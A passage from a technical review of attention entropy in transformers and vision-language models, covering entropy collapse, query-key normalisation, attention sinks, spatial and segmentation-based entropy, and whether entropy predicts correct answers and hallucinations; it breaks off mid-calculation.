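A higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, can also increase the scale. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned Vision Transformer. Its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They called this extreme concentration of attention "entropy collapse" and also found it in translation, speech and language models.

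They also changed the scale directly while training an image classifier, by cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1, which multiplies every score by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, during learning-rate warmup, entropy in the first layer dropped sharply and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy dropped less and the model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than without the change.

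The first layer's inputs do not depend on the temperature, so the ranking of patches in each of its heads was the same immediately after the temperature was cut. The immediate fall in entropy in that layer came only from rescaling the scores. The experiment is weaker evidence that low entropy itself destabilises training, because multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies the gradients that flow back through them to the queries and keys.

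Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower limit on entropy. Let σ be the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices (the most by which they can stretch a vector) multiplied by a similar measure of the inputs. For T tokens,

$$H \ge \log\left(1 + (T-1)e^{-g}\right) + \frac{(T-1)\, g\, e^{-g}}{1 + (T-1)e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{T}{T-1}}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of a head in which one token's score exceeds all the others by g. With 576 tokens, the limit is 5.55 nats at σ = 5, 0.28 at σ = 10 and about 0.00002 at σ = 20. Modest growth in the weights can therefore allow entropy to collapse. Even large weights don't guarantee a collapse, since a head can still give many tokens similar scores.

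Their remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a single learned number, so that the scale changes more smoothly. The ordinary model diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With the remedy, and without the usual normalisation layers, the model trained successfully under all eight and reached an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent.

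### Query-key normalisation

Another way to control the scale is to fix the lengths of the queries and keys. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) starts from the fact that softmax depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 760, 752 and 750 give the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. In both cases the first token gets 99.96 per cent of the attention, even though 760 is only about 1 per cent more than 752. The method scales every query and key to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It then multiplies this cosine by a learned number g.

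Without that multiplier, attention could hardly be selective. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with g = 1, one token among 576 can receive at most 1.3 per cent of the attention, compared with 97 per cent when g = 5. In the paper's heat maps of four heads from a translation model, attention is more diffuse with normalisation than without it.

Training still sets the scale of attention scores in a normalised model, through learned multipliers. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) tracks the largest attention score in a language model that normalises queries and keys and then scales each dimension by a learned multiplier. This score rose early in training and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to growth in the multipliers. Weight decay on the query and key matrices would have little direct effect on the scale here, since normalisation cancels any change in their overall size.

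Normalising both the query and key vectors prevents a query from adjusting its own multiplier. Govindarajan and colleagues object that this forces every token in a head to have the same sharpness, but that is too strong, because a query close to one key and far from the rest will still have lower entropy than a query at similar angles to all of them. Their alternative, QUEST, normalises only the keys. The angles then determine the ranking and the query's length determines the scale, so a researcher could measure the two separately.

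In small image classifiers trained on ImageNet, QUEST reached 73.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.6 for standard attention and between 71.6 and 72.5 for three versions that normalise both queries and keys. The choice of normalisation has little effect on accuracy in these models, but it changes how their attention scores can grow. If one VLM uses query-key normalisation and another doesn't, their entropy could differ partly for this reason.

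### The same tokens after different training

Muhtar and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens and measured all of them at the same evaluation lengths, so the number of tokens at evaluation cannot explain the differences in entropy. At every length, the models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy. The paper presents this result only as a plot.

For fixed scores, softmax gives flatter distributions over longer sequences, as the dilution examples showed, not more peaked ones as Muhtar and colleagues suggest. Sequence length also could not explain a difference between models that read equally long texts. More likely, a model trained on sequences of thousands of tokens learns larger score differences to pick out the tokens it needs, and keeps those differences when it reads a short text. This remains a hypothesis because Muhtar and colleagues did not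 measure score scale. The number of updates may also matter, since they gave the models with longer sequences fewer training steps to keep total computation constant.

The model with the lowest entropy predicted text worse than several models with higher entropy. Perplexity was 18.51 for the model trained on 256 tokens, 14.51 for 2,048, 14.52 for 4,096 and 16.30 for 8,192.

The order of the training text also matters. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in their normal order, reversed, or shuffled by a fixed rule. An ideal model would reach the same perplexity in all three cases, because the probability of a whole text does not depend on the order in which its tokens are predicted.

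The forward and backward models had similar perplexities and similar normalised entropies, with the largest entropy differences in the early layers. Models trained on shuffled text had much higher entropy in the early and middle layers, but they also predicted much worse, so this gap isn't evidence that equally good models can differ widely in entropy. Entropy was near its maximum before training, when attention scores are close to zero, so almost any training that starts from random weights can be expected to lower it somewhat.

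Santiago Toledo and Martínez come closer to a comparison at equal accuracy. They trained a small Vision Transformer, with 64 heads in total, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They kept the architecture and optimiser fixed and varied three techniques. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, AutoAugment alters shapes and colours, and label smoothing makes the target answers less absolute. The table gives the lowest normalised entropy of any head, and the shortest average distance over which any head attended, as a share of the image's diagonal.

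| Training | Accuracy (%) | Lowest head entropy | Shortest attention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.53 | 0.551 | 0.316 |
| CutMix only | 55.12 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment only | 55.22 | 0.763 | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing only | 49.19 | 0.635 | 0.315 |
| All three | 63.38 | 0.047 | 0.008 |

CutMix and AutoAugment improved accuracy by almost the same amount but moved the lowest entropy in opposite directions. With 64 patches, 0.096 corresponds to about 1.5 effective tokens and 0.763 to about 24. A researcher who tested only CutMix might have concluded that sharper attention explained the gain.

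The distances show that CutMix also made some heads attend almost entirely to nearby patches, so this was more than a change of scale. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix teaches the early layers to use local detail, because part of each image may be missing. The experiment shows that entropy and accuracy don't always change together, but it doesn't show that the ranking of patches stayed the same. It used only one training run per condition, and the lowest head entropy describes only the most extreme head. The highest head entropy was similar with CutMix and AutoAugment, at 0.941 and 0.986.

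Fine-tuning an image model can change entropy too. In the clearest attempt to measure this, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a classifier on blurred images, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9 to as much as 75.3 per cent. They also measured the difference in entropy between clean and blurred versions of the same pictures. Fine-tuning changed this difference, but they first interpret a negative value as a sign that attention is more concentrated on the blurred image, and later interpret a high positive value the same way. It is therefore unclear which direction the effect runs, or whether fine-tuning helps the model focus on specific patches, as they suggest.

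### What is known for vision-language models

Fewer studies have measured entropy before and after training in VLMs. *LaViT* reports lower entropy after training, and *What do vision-language models see in the context?* compares entropy in Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning, but averages it over heads and examples. Two studies of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, measured how much attention the image receives instead of entropy.

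*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared models from three training recipes before and after their reinforcement learning stage. In all three, reasoning tokens gave more attention to visual tokens afterwards, mainly in the middle and late layers. The paper measured this as the total attention a reasoning token gives to visual tokens, averaged over heads and reasoning tokens, then divided by N, the number of visual tokens. This measure does not depend on how widely a head spreads its attention across the visual tokens.

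A small example shows how mass and entropy can change separately. Add a text token with a score of 4 to the four patches with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The image then receives 36 per cent of the attention:

| Change in scores | Visual attention mass (%) | H over the patches (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0.95 |
| Add 1 to each patch's score | 61 | 0.95 |
| Double all scores, including the text token's | 14 | 0.46 |

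Adding 1 to each visual score raises the image's share without changing entropy. Doubling every score lowers both, and the share falls because the text token started with the highest score. The ranking of the patches is the same in all three rows. The increase that Li and colleagues found is compatible with higher, lower or unchanged entropy.

Their other experiments show that the layers where attention increased are important, since keeping the middle or late layers fixed during reinforcement learning removed most of the gains, while fixing the early layers did much less harm. But more attention to the image did not reliably come with better perception. The models did not consistently improve on a vision test that counted only questions they answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place.

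Training can also change visual attention unevenly across layers. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewards a VLM for writing an image description that lets it answer the question without looking at the image again. After training, visual attention rose in layers 0 to 7, fell in layers 8 to 13 and rose again in layers 14 to 27, with the largest increases at layer 6 (10.2 per cent) and layer 20 (9.2 per cent).

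The calculation behind these percentages is unclear. The paper describes it as an L2 distance between attention weights before and after training, but a distance cannot be negative, so it cannot show a fall. The paper also gives the sample as 1,000 images in one sentence and 50 in the next. The figures suggest that layers change in different directions, but they don't show whether attention within the image became wider or narrower.

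*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) uses a third method, which rewards a model for attending to an annotated target region. The reward is higher when the average attention on the target's tokens is higher relative to the average across all visual tokens. The paper calls the resulting skill "attention-sharpening". If the target covers 100 of 576 tokens, a head that spreads its visual attention evenly over the target has an entropy of 4.61 nats, and a head that puts all of it on one target token has an entropy of 0. Both receive the same reward if they give the image the same total attention. The method may well lower entropy by moving attention out of the background, but it does not reward concentrating attention within the target.

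### Is sharper attention better attention?

Doubling the four scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 lowers a head's normalised entropy from 0.68 to 0.33 without giving it any new information about which patch matters. Some training methods rely on the idea that sharper attention is more selective and therefore useful, regardless of what lowered the entropy. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) treats low entropy as a sign of confidence and applies less regularisation where attention is concentrated. By that standard, the head would look much more confident after its scores were doubled.

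Sharpening attention does help when dilution is the problem, as when rescaling restored a model's ability to retrieve a fact from long texts. *ENCORE* (2026) offers some evidence for this in VLMs. It uses the entropy between image and text as a training signal to teach the model to pick out tokens relevant to the question, and reports state-of-the-art results on ten visual question-answering benchmarks. But it also uses entropy to choose how to crop each image, so the overall results don't isolate the benefit of sharper attention.

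In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in small language models. They trained the models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on tasks such as finding the value paired with a given marker among 30 pairs. One of the algorithms, STACK, adds items to a list and removes them, and the model must predict what remains. After both stages, five of the eight heads in a STACK-trained model had an entropy near 0.8 nats (about 2.2 effective tokens), while the other three were near 3.0 nats (about 20).

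Jiang and colleagues then started new models with only some of the pretrained heads. Transferring the three heads with the lowest entropy helped as much as transferring all the attention layers, and sometimes more. Transferring the three with the highest entropy gave results close to those of a model without pretrained attention. So far, this fits the view that low-entropy heads are the useful ones.

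To test whether sharpness was enough, they added a penalty to a model without the first stage, pushing three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8 nats. Across ten repetitions, this model did substantially worse at finding the value than the one with STACK-trained heads. Jiang and colleagues conclude that low entropy is probably a side effect of what the useful heads had learned rather than the cause of their success.

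The result is good evidence that forcing heads to concentrate doesn't teach them where to attend, but it is weaker evidence about whether the useful heads needed to be sharp. The penalty may have interfered with learning the task, and the pretrained heads also included other learned weights. A better test would keep those heads and lower only their score scale, which would raise their entropy without changing their rankings. These models had just two layers, so the result may not carry over to large VLMs.

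Training can sharpen attention around the wrong clue. Govindarajan and colleagues built a task in which a model must find one unusual vector in a sequence and copy the answer stored there. In about half of the training examples, that vector also carried an easily recognised pattern. Many models with standard attention learned to look for the pattern and failed when it was absent. In the failed runs, the keys of the vectors with the pattern had grown longer during training, which concentrated attention on them. With QUEST, 58 per cent of runs reached the correct solution, more than with standard attention. Normalising both queries and keys almost never worked, partly because it discarded information stored in the vectors' lengths.

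## Does concentrated attention mean the model is using the right part of the image?

Low entropy means that a few visual tokens receive most of the attention a head gives to the image. Those tokens may lie in the wrong part of the image, receive only a small share of the head's total attention, or receive the same attention in every image. Even when they cover the right object, the model's answer may not depend on them.

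### Where the attention falls

Unlike patch entropy, spatial entropy depends on where the attended patches lie. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use it to find heads that locate the object a text refers to. They arrange one head's visual weights on the image grid and mark every patch whose weight is above the mean. They then group marked patches that touch, including diagonally, into connected regions $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ and compute the entropy of the regions' shares of the marked area:

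$$P_i = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}, \qquad H_{\text{spatial}} = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

Suppose four patches in a 4 by 4 grid have 20 per cent of the attention each and the other twelve share the rest equally. Patch entropy is 2.11 nats wherever the four strong patches lie. Spatial entropy is 0 if they form a 2 by 2 block, which is one region, but log 4, or 1.39 nats, if they lie in the four corners and form four equal regions.

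Kang and colleagues' formula measures how fragmented the marked area is, not how large. One region covering half the picture scores 0, as does one isolated patch, and marking only the four corners gives a score above 1. This doesn't match their description of the measure as running from 0, when attention is on a single region, to 1, when it covers the image evenly. Because the formula uses each region's share of the marked area rather than its share of attention, a patch just above the mean counts as much as a patch with half of the attention.

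Attention concentrated on a single irrelevant patch gets a perfect score for spatial entropy, so the researchers add a second criterion, visual attention mass, which is the share of attention that goes to the image. They measure attention from the last text token across 1,000 image-text pairs and keep the heads that give enough of it to the image, at least 24 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each pair, they list the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy, then rank heads by how often they appear on these lists. To locate an object in a new image, they smooth the attention maps of the three top-ranked heads, add them together and draw a box around the strongest area.

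The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-13B's heads gave a correct box on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object.

| How the three heads were chosen | Correct boxes (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention mass only | 23.9 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 |
| Both criteria, new heads for each image | 67.4 |
| Both criteria, the same heads for every image | 87.2 |

The best earlier method that needed no training scored 65.0 per cent, and Shikra-13B, a VLM trained to give coordinates, scored 87.8. The three heads therefore did well for part of an unmodified model. But low spatial entropy on a single image is weak evidence that a head has found the right object. Picking the most compact maps afresh for each image lowered the score by 20 points, because a compact cluster may not lie on the object. Heads whose maps are compact across many image-text pairs are more likely to attend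 to what the text describes. Annotations support this. In every model tested, a head's rank correlated at above 0.7 with how well its map overlapped the outlines of the objects.

The heads can also locate objects when the model can't write their coordinates correctly. On a related dataset, LLaVA-1.5-13B got 5.3 per cent of boxes right when it wrote the coordinates itself, compared with 84.3 per cent when the boxes came from the three heads.

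*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* groups patches by what they show instead of by whether they touch. A separate segmentation model labels each patch, for example as dog, sofa or wall. The method adds up the rescaled attention p(c) on each label c and divides the entropy of these totals by its maximum for the number of labels |C|:

$$\text{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

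If a head spreads its attention evenly over two equally large dogs that together cover 100 patches, patch entropy is 4.61 nats and spatial entropy is 0.69 nats, but SAE is 0. This correction is sensible because a large object, or several of the same kind, should not make attention look uncertain.

SAE can also mislead. If a wall covers 90 per cent of the patches and a dog covers the rest, a head that attends equally to every patch has an SAE of 0.47, which looks fairly focused. SAE also does not measure whether the label matches the word the model is writing, so a head that attends only to the sofa while the model writes "dog" scores 0, the same as if it attended only to the dog.

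The paper's score for detecting hallucinated objects is 1 − SAE multiplied by the visual attention mass. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 1,000 photographs, this score had an AUROC of 0.766, so a randomly chosen real object outscored a randomly chosen hallucinated one 76.6 per cent of the time. The best competing method reached 0.749. This small gain is for the combined score, not for SAE alone.

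The paper also uses SAE to intervene while the model writes captions, by raising the scores of visual tokens in heads with high SAE. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.9 to 24.2 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 per cent. With a slightly stronger setting, only 2.6 per cent of captions contained a hallucination, mostly because the model named fewer objects, and the captions mentioned just 37.8 per cent of the real ones.

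Even at the milder setting, the improvement may not come from better-placed attention. The correction adds a positive amount to every visual token's score, so it also raises the image's share of total attention. Replacing the labels with plain blocks of neighbouring patches, which contain no information about objects, still produced a little under half of the full effect, lowering the hallucination figure to 37.4 per cent.

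### How much attention the image gets

In a model with 576 visual tokens, one head might give the image 2 per cent of its attention, with 90 per cent of that on one patch and the rest spread evenly over the others. Its visual entropy is 0.96 nats, or 2.6 effective tokens, but the top patch receives only 1.8 per cent of the head's total attention. A second head might give the image 60 per cent of its attention, spread evenly over the 60 patches of the relevant object. Its entropy is 4.09 nats, so it looks far more diffuse, although it gives the object over thirty times as much attention as the first head gives its top patch.

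Reporting the visual attention mass beside the entropy exposes this difference, but it does not show that the model has interpreted the image correctly. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the bat in a cricket photograph was under the batter's body. It was not, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. "Yes" overtook "no" in the intermediate layers while the visual attention mass was high, and the mass peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. Neither increasing attention to the image nor flagging low mass would have caught this error.

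The statistics behind the example are weaker evidence. Among questions that the model answered wrongly, Cao and colleagues found that the answer favoured at the layer with the largest visual attention mass was correct in only 7.7 per cent of cases. But if the mass often peaks near the last layer, as in the cricket example, the answer favoured there will nearly always match the wrong final answer, whether or not attention is related to the error. Testing whether high mass goes with errors would also require questions that the model answered correctly.

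Their alternative is Laplacian energy, which compares each patch's weight with those of its neighbours and is high when attention changes abruptly between them. Like spatial entropy, it depends on how the weights are arranged. The layer with the least energy favoured the correct answer in 43 per cent of the same cases, far above 7.7 per cent, but the questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The energy calculation also uses attention weights before rescaling, so doubling the image's share of attention doubles the energy even if the pattern stays the same. The cricket case is a counterexample to the idea that enough visual attention prevents hallucination, but the averages do not show how common such cases are.

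### Attention sinks in the image

A head can look focused while attending to something irrelevant, such as the separator tokens in BERT or certain patches of an image. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to the same few patches whatever word it is processing, whether "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches lie in the background. The patches' internal vectors have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the vector of the token that marks the start of a text, a well-known attention sink in language models. Blocking text tokens from attending to these patches hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably.

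Something similar had already appeared in image encoders. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that Vision Transformers produce unusually large vectors at some background patches, which distort the attention maps. They concluded that the encoder was using these patches to store information about the whole image, and added extra tokens, called registers, to store it instead.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, dispute that sink tokens carry useful information about the image in VLMs. They averaged the encoder's sink tokens within each of 1,000 images, and the averages were nearly identical across images, with similarities above 0.99. Removing these tokens from LLaVA-1.5 left its average benchmark score essentially unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7. The removal result is better evidence than the similarity, because averaging makes vectors look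 more alike. Removal shows that the tested tasks do not need these tokens, though other tokens might hold the same information.

In the same study, the image tokens that acted as sinks in the language model were different from the encoder's sinks, but they too were nearly the same for every picture. Fan and colleagues also describe a third, much larger group of "dead" tokens, which carry no information specific to the image and receive little attention. Sink and dead tokens together made up about 40 per cent of the visual tokens. If only 60 per cent of 576 tokens carry content, a head that attends evenly to all of the content has an entropy of 5.85 nats, half a nat below the maximum of 6.36. The head would look slightly selective even though it favours no part of the content.

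Changing the question is a simple way to look for sinks. *SAGE* (2026) shows a VLM's attention maps for three different prompts about one image. In the early and final layers, attention collapsed onto nearly the same regions each time, and only the middle layers followed the prompt. This makes it riskier to display only the layer with the lowest entropy, as *V-GIFT* did.

### How removing sinks changes the entropy

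Let one sink hold a share s of the visual attention, and let $H_r$ be the entropy of the remaining attention after rescaling it to sum to one. The total entropy is then

$$H = h(s) + (1 - s)\,H_r, \qquad h(s) = -s \log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

Since h(s) is never more than 0.69 nats, a large sink pulls H down almost regardless of what the head does with the rest of its attention. Two heads can even change places when the sink is removed:

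| | Sink's share | Remaining attention | H with sink (nats) | H without sink (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 90% | even over 100 tokens | 0.79 | 4.61 |
| Head B | 10% | even over 10 tokens | 2.40 | 2.30 |

A looks much more focused than B when the sink is included, but once the sink is removed, A spreads its attention over ten times as many tokens as B. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) proves that such reversals are possible whenever there are at least two tokens besides the sink. They occur only if the two heads give the sink different shares of their attention. If the shares are equal, then by the formula, removing the sink magnifies the difference in their entropies but cannot reverse it.

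A text-only measurement gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), the average attention entropy of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model was 1.21 nats (about 3 effective tokens) with the first token of the text included and 2.61 nats (about 14) without it.

Visual sinks can be just as dominant. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten VLMs in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly across the image. In seven of the models, sinks held 24 to 81 per cent of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens held 66 per cent. If four sinks shared that amount equally and 1,000 other tokens shared the rest evenly, the entropy would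 be 3.91 nats, or 50 effective tokens. Without the sinks, it would be 6.91 nats, or 1,000 effective tokens.

The sinks mostly come from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder, but the first is built on Qwen2.5 and the second on Qwen3. Sinks received 2 per cent of the attention on the image in the Qwen2.5 model and 24 per cent in the Qwen3 model. If attention over the other image tokens has an entropy of 6 nats, a single sink that takes 24 per cent of the attention lowers the total entropy by about 0.9 nats. That is almost five times the fall that *LaViT* attributed to more focused attention. It could appear between these two models even if they attended to the content in the same way.

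Zhang and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in nearly the same direction as that of the text sink, the token outside the image that receives the most attention. When they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key, those eight took 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image. With 1,000 visual tokens, this would force the entropy below 2.9 nats, even though the patches were picked at random.

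They then did the reverse and removed the part of real sinks' keys that pointed in this direction. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest share of attention held by any one image token fell from 25 to 4 per cent. The paper does not give the entropy of the edited maps, but a distribution with no weight above 4 per cent must have an entropy of at least log 25, or 3.2 nats. The freed attention went back to the text sink, and the object asked about received no more than before. Even so, the most-attended image token, which had never been on the object before the edit, now fell on it in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by at most three points.

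In four of the seven models with sinks, visual attention became much less concentrated and the map became more accurate, while the answers stayed almost the same. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports the same movement of attention in one example, where text sinks received about 95 per cent of the attention that had gone to the visual sinks.

The other three models with sinks, all from Google's Gemma-4 family, are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is too far from the question to be included. Some image tokens serve as sinks instead, but they also supply most of the information these layers pass on. Editing those tokens changed the output noticeably. Excluding sinks from an entropy calculation is therefore reasonable only after checking that the model does not rely on them.

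### What the head takes from an attended token

The difference between Gemma-4 and the other models comes from the value vectors. A head multiplies each value vector $v_i$ by its attention weight $a_i$, so a token with a large weight but a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens with BERT's separator tokens. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector $a_i v_i$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it, instead of the weight alone.

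In the earlier four-patch example, the weights were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the first patch's value vector is a tenth as long as the others', the contributions are 0.07, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the patch the head appears to concentrate on contributes the least. Rescaled to sum to one, the contributions have an entropy of 1.38 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39.

Many visual sinks receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the attention output. In the four models without Gemma-4's restricted layers, Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output.

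Value vectors may matter less to the entropy away from sinks. For the LLaMA model with the first token excluded, *Contribution Weights* reports an average attention entropy of 2.61 nats. Accounting for the length of the value vectors lowers this to 2.58. Also accounting for their direction, which matters because vectors pointing in different directions can partly cancel, lowers it to 2.27. The sink was the more serious problem in this model, since correcting for it changed the entropy by 1.40 nats, compared with at most 0.34 for the value vectors.

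Researchers have also disputed whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers built from recurrent networks. In one test, they shuffled a trained model's attention weights among the words, which leaves the entropy unchanged. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, so it made little difference which words the attention was concentrated on.

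Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights afterwards does not show that they were arbitrary. They also trained classifiers with attention fixed at uniform, which has the highest possible entropy. These did about as well as classifiers with learned attention on some datasets and worse on others. Attention can therefore be informative, but its entropy is worth interpreting only where the model needs attention to be selective. Neither side's experiments suggest that low entropy by itself identifies the words that mattered. VLMs also have hundreds of attention heads, whereas these classifiers had one attention layer, so the effect of any one distribution is even harder to infer.

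### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

The answer can be wrong even when attention is concentrated on the right region and that region is not a sink. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, marked patches received much more attention on average than unmarked ones, whether the model answered correctly or not. In one error, the model's attention was on the correct evidence, but it connected the words "logitech" and "nano receiver", apparently because they often occur together in text.

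This is compatible with *LaViT*, where the share of attention inside the target was twice as high for correct answers as for incorrect ones. Attention to the evidence can be well above the background level in wrong answers and still be lower than in right ones. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), which tests how VLMs read text presented as an image, found that incorrect answers attended to the evidence "almost as well as correct ones". The difference in attention between correct and incorrect answers seems to vary with the task, and attention to the evidence does not guarantee a correct answer in any of these studies.

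Liu and colleagues then tested whether attention could improve the models' answers. They took the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions, used that attention as a mask to darken the rest of the picture, and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by 5.67 points on average across eight models. For technical reasons, four of the eight received pictures masked with Qwen2.5-VL's attention, so their gains do not show that their own attention had found the evidence. The four models that used their own attention improved by 5.5 points on average, so the main result does not depend on the other four.

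This suggests that the models had located useful evidence without making full use of it. But darkening the background also removes distractions before the image encoder processes the picture, so the result does not show that the attention itself was sufficient. In selected examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), increasing the attention on the target object was enough to correct the answer, which means the model had encoded the evidence but attended to it too little.

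Results differ on how much it helps to redirect attention away from sinks. Kang and colleagues moved 60 per cent of the sinks' attention to other visual tokens, but only in heads that already attended to image content. Scores rose on every benchmark tested, usually by a few points or less, though some of the gains may come from setting the threshold for selecting heads separately for each type of task. Applying the same change to all heads left the model unable to answer. When Zhang and colleagues forced the attention freed from sinks back onto the image, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not change. Extra attention probably helps only in particular heads and on particular questions.

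*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) comes closest to separating where attention falls from how sharp it is. It studies VLMs that, like the one in *LaViT*, produce vectors that do not correspond to words before they answer. It took questions that a model answered correctly only with these extra steps, removed the steps, and changed the attention at the moment of answering. The image's total share of attention stayed fixed, but its distribution over the image was either the one from the removed steps or one with the same entropy at random locations. Any difference between these two conditions must come from where the attention falls. The paper concludes that the distribution does affect the answer, but even an ideal "oracle" distribution recovered the correct answer to only 49 to 60 per cent of the questions.

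An attention map cannot show how much an answer depends on a region, so that dependence has to be tested separately. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) blocks text tokens from attending to the target region in every layer and compares the effect with that of blocking attention to the same number of tokens elsewhere. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the study behind the VLM Reliability Probe, also pairs its attention measures with a patch-masking test.

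Such interventions can also reveal failures that begin earlier. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) examined questions that require several operations, including selecting an object. The model's answer depended heavily on its internal representation of the target object when it selected correctly, but barely when it selected wrongly. In the wrong cases, then, the model had failed to pick up the evidence. Blocking the answer token's direct attention to the object made almost no difference in either case, so the information presumably reached the answer through other tokens. The entropy of the answer token's attention would not have reflected that route.

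## Does attention entropy predict correct answers and hallucinations?

Studies disagree about whether attention entropy predicts when a VLM is right. One found lower accuracy at higher entropy, another found no relationship, and a third found higher entropy in correct answers. Studies of individual words in captions mostly find that attention is more scattered when a model names an object that is not in the image. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the studies measure different quantities and partly because a curve can look steep even when the relationship is weak.

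### Lower accuracy at higher entropy

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, report the clearest link between dispersed attention and wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. For each question, they computed the entropy of each layer's attention to the visual tokens at the last step of the answer, then averaged over layers. When they grouped the questions by this average, accuracy fell from about 76 per cent in the group at 5.1 to about 65 per cent in the group at 6.8.

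Ge and colleagues also measured each picture's complexity in two ways. Texture complexity is the share of pixels that an edge detector marks as edges. Colour complexity is the normalised entropy of the picture's hues, sorted into 180 bins. Average attention entropy rose almost linearly with both. They conclude that complex pictures disperse a model's attention and that this dispersion impairs its reasoning.

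The paper's formula does not divide by log N, so image size could affect the result if the number of visual tokens varied. A fixed input size would rule this out, and the paper gives 448 by 448 pixels for Qwen models. But at that size Qwen2.5-VL produces 256 tokens, which limits the entropy to log 256, or 5.55 nats. An entropy of 6.8 nats needs at least 898 tokens. Either the model received larger images in this experiment, or the values are in bits, although the formula uses natural logarithms.

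Another measurement in the paper suggests that the pictures were larger. In layers 20 to 25 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the average entropy deficit on 500 TextVQA images was 0.812 nats. A picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels gives about 1,000 tokens, so with that deficit its entropy would be 6.1 nats, near the middle of the reported range. With 256 tokens, the entropy would be 4.7 nats, or 6.8 bits, at the top of the range. The deficit had a standard deviation of 0.271 nats. If every picture had the same number of tokens, entropy would vary exactly as much as the deficit. But the groups span 1.7 nats, more than six times that standard deviation. Some of that span probably comes from image size, although the two measurements may cover different models and layers.

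It is less clear whether image size could produce the fall in accuracy. A larger picture has a higher entropy ceiling, but it also makes small text easier to read, which would tend to raise accuracy with entropy. The positive link between entropy and texture is probably real, because size would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Doubling a picture's width and height roughly doubles the number of edge pixels but quadruples the total, so enlargement lowers texture complexity while raising the entropy ceiling. Plotting accuracy against the deficit, or resizing every picture to the same number of tokens, would show how much of the accuracy curve remains after accounting for size.

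### A steep curve from a weak relationship

Ge and colleagues describe the correlation between entropy and accuracy as strongly negative. That is true of the group averages, but averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. A rough calculation estimates how well entropy would predict a single answer.

Accuracy fell by 11 points over 1.7 nats. If that range covers about four standard deviations of entropy, one standard deviation is 0.425 nats and goes with a change of 2.75 points. A variable that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has a standard deviation of about 0.46 when 70 per cent of answers are correct. The correlation for individual questions is then

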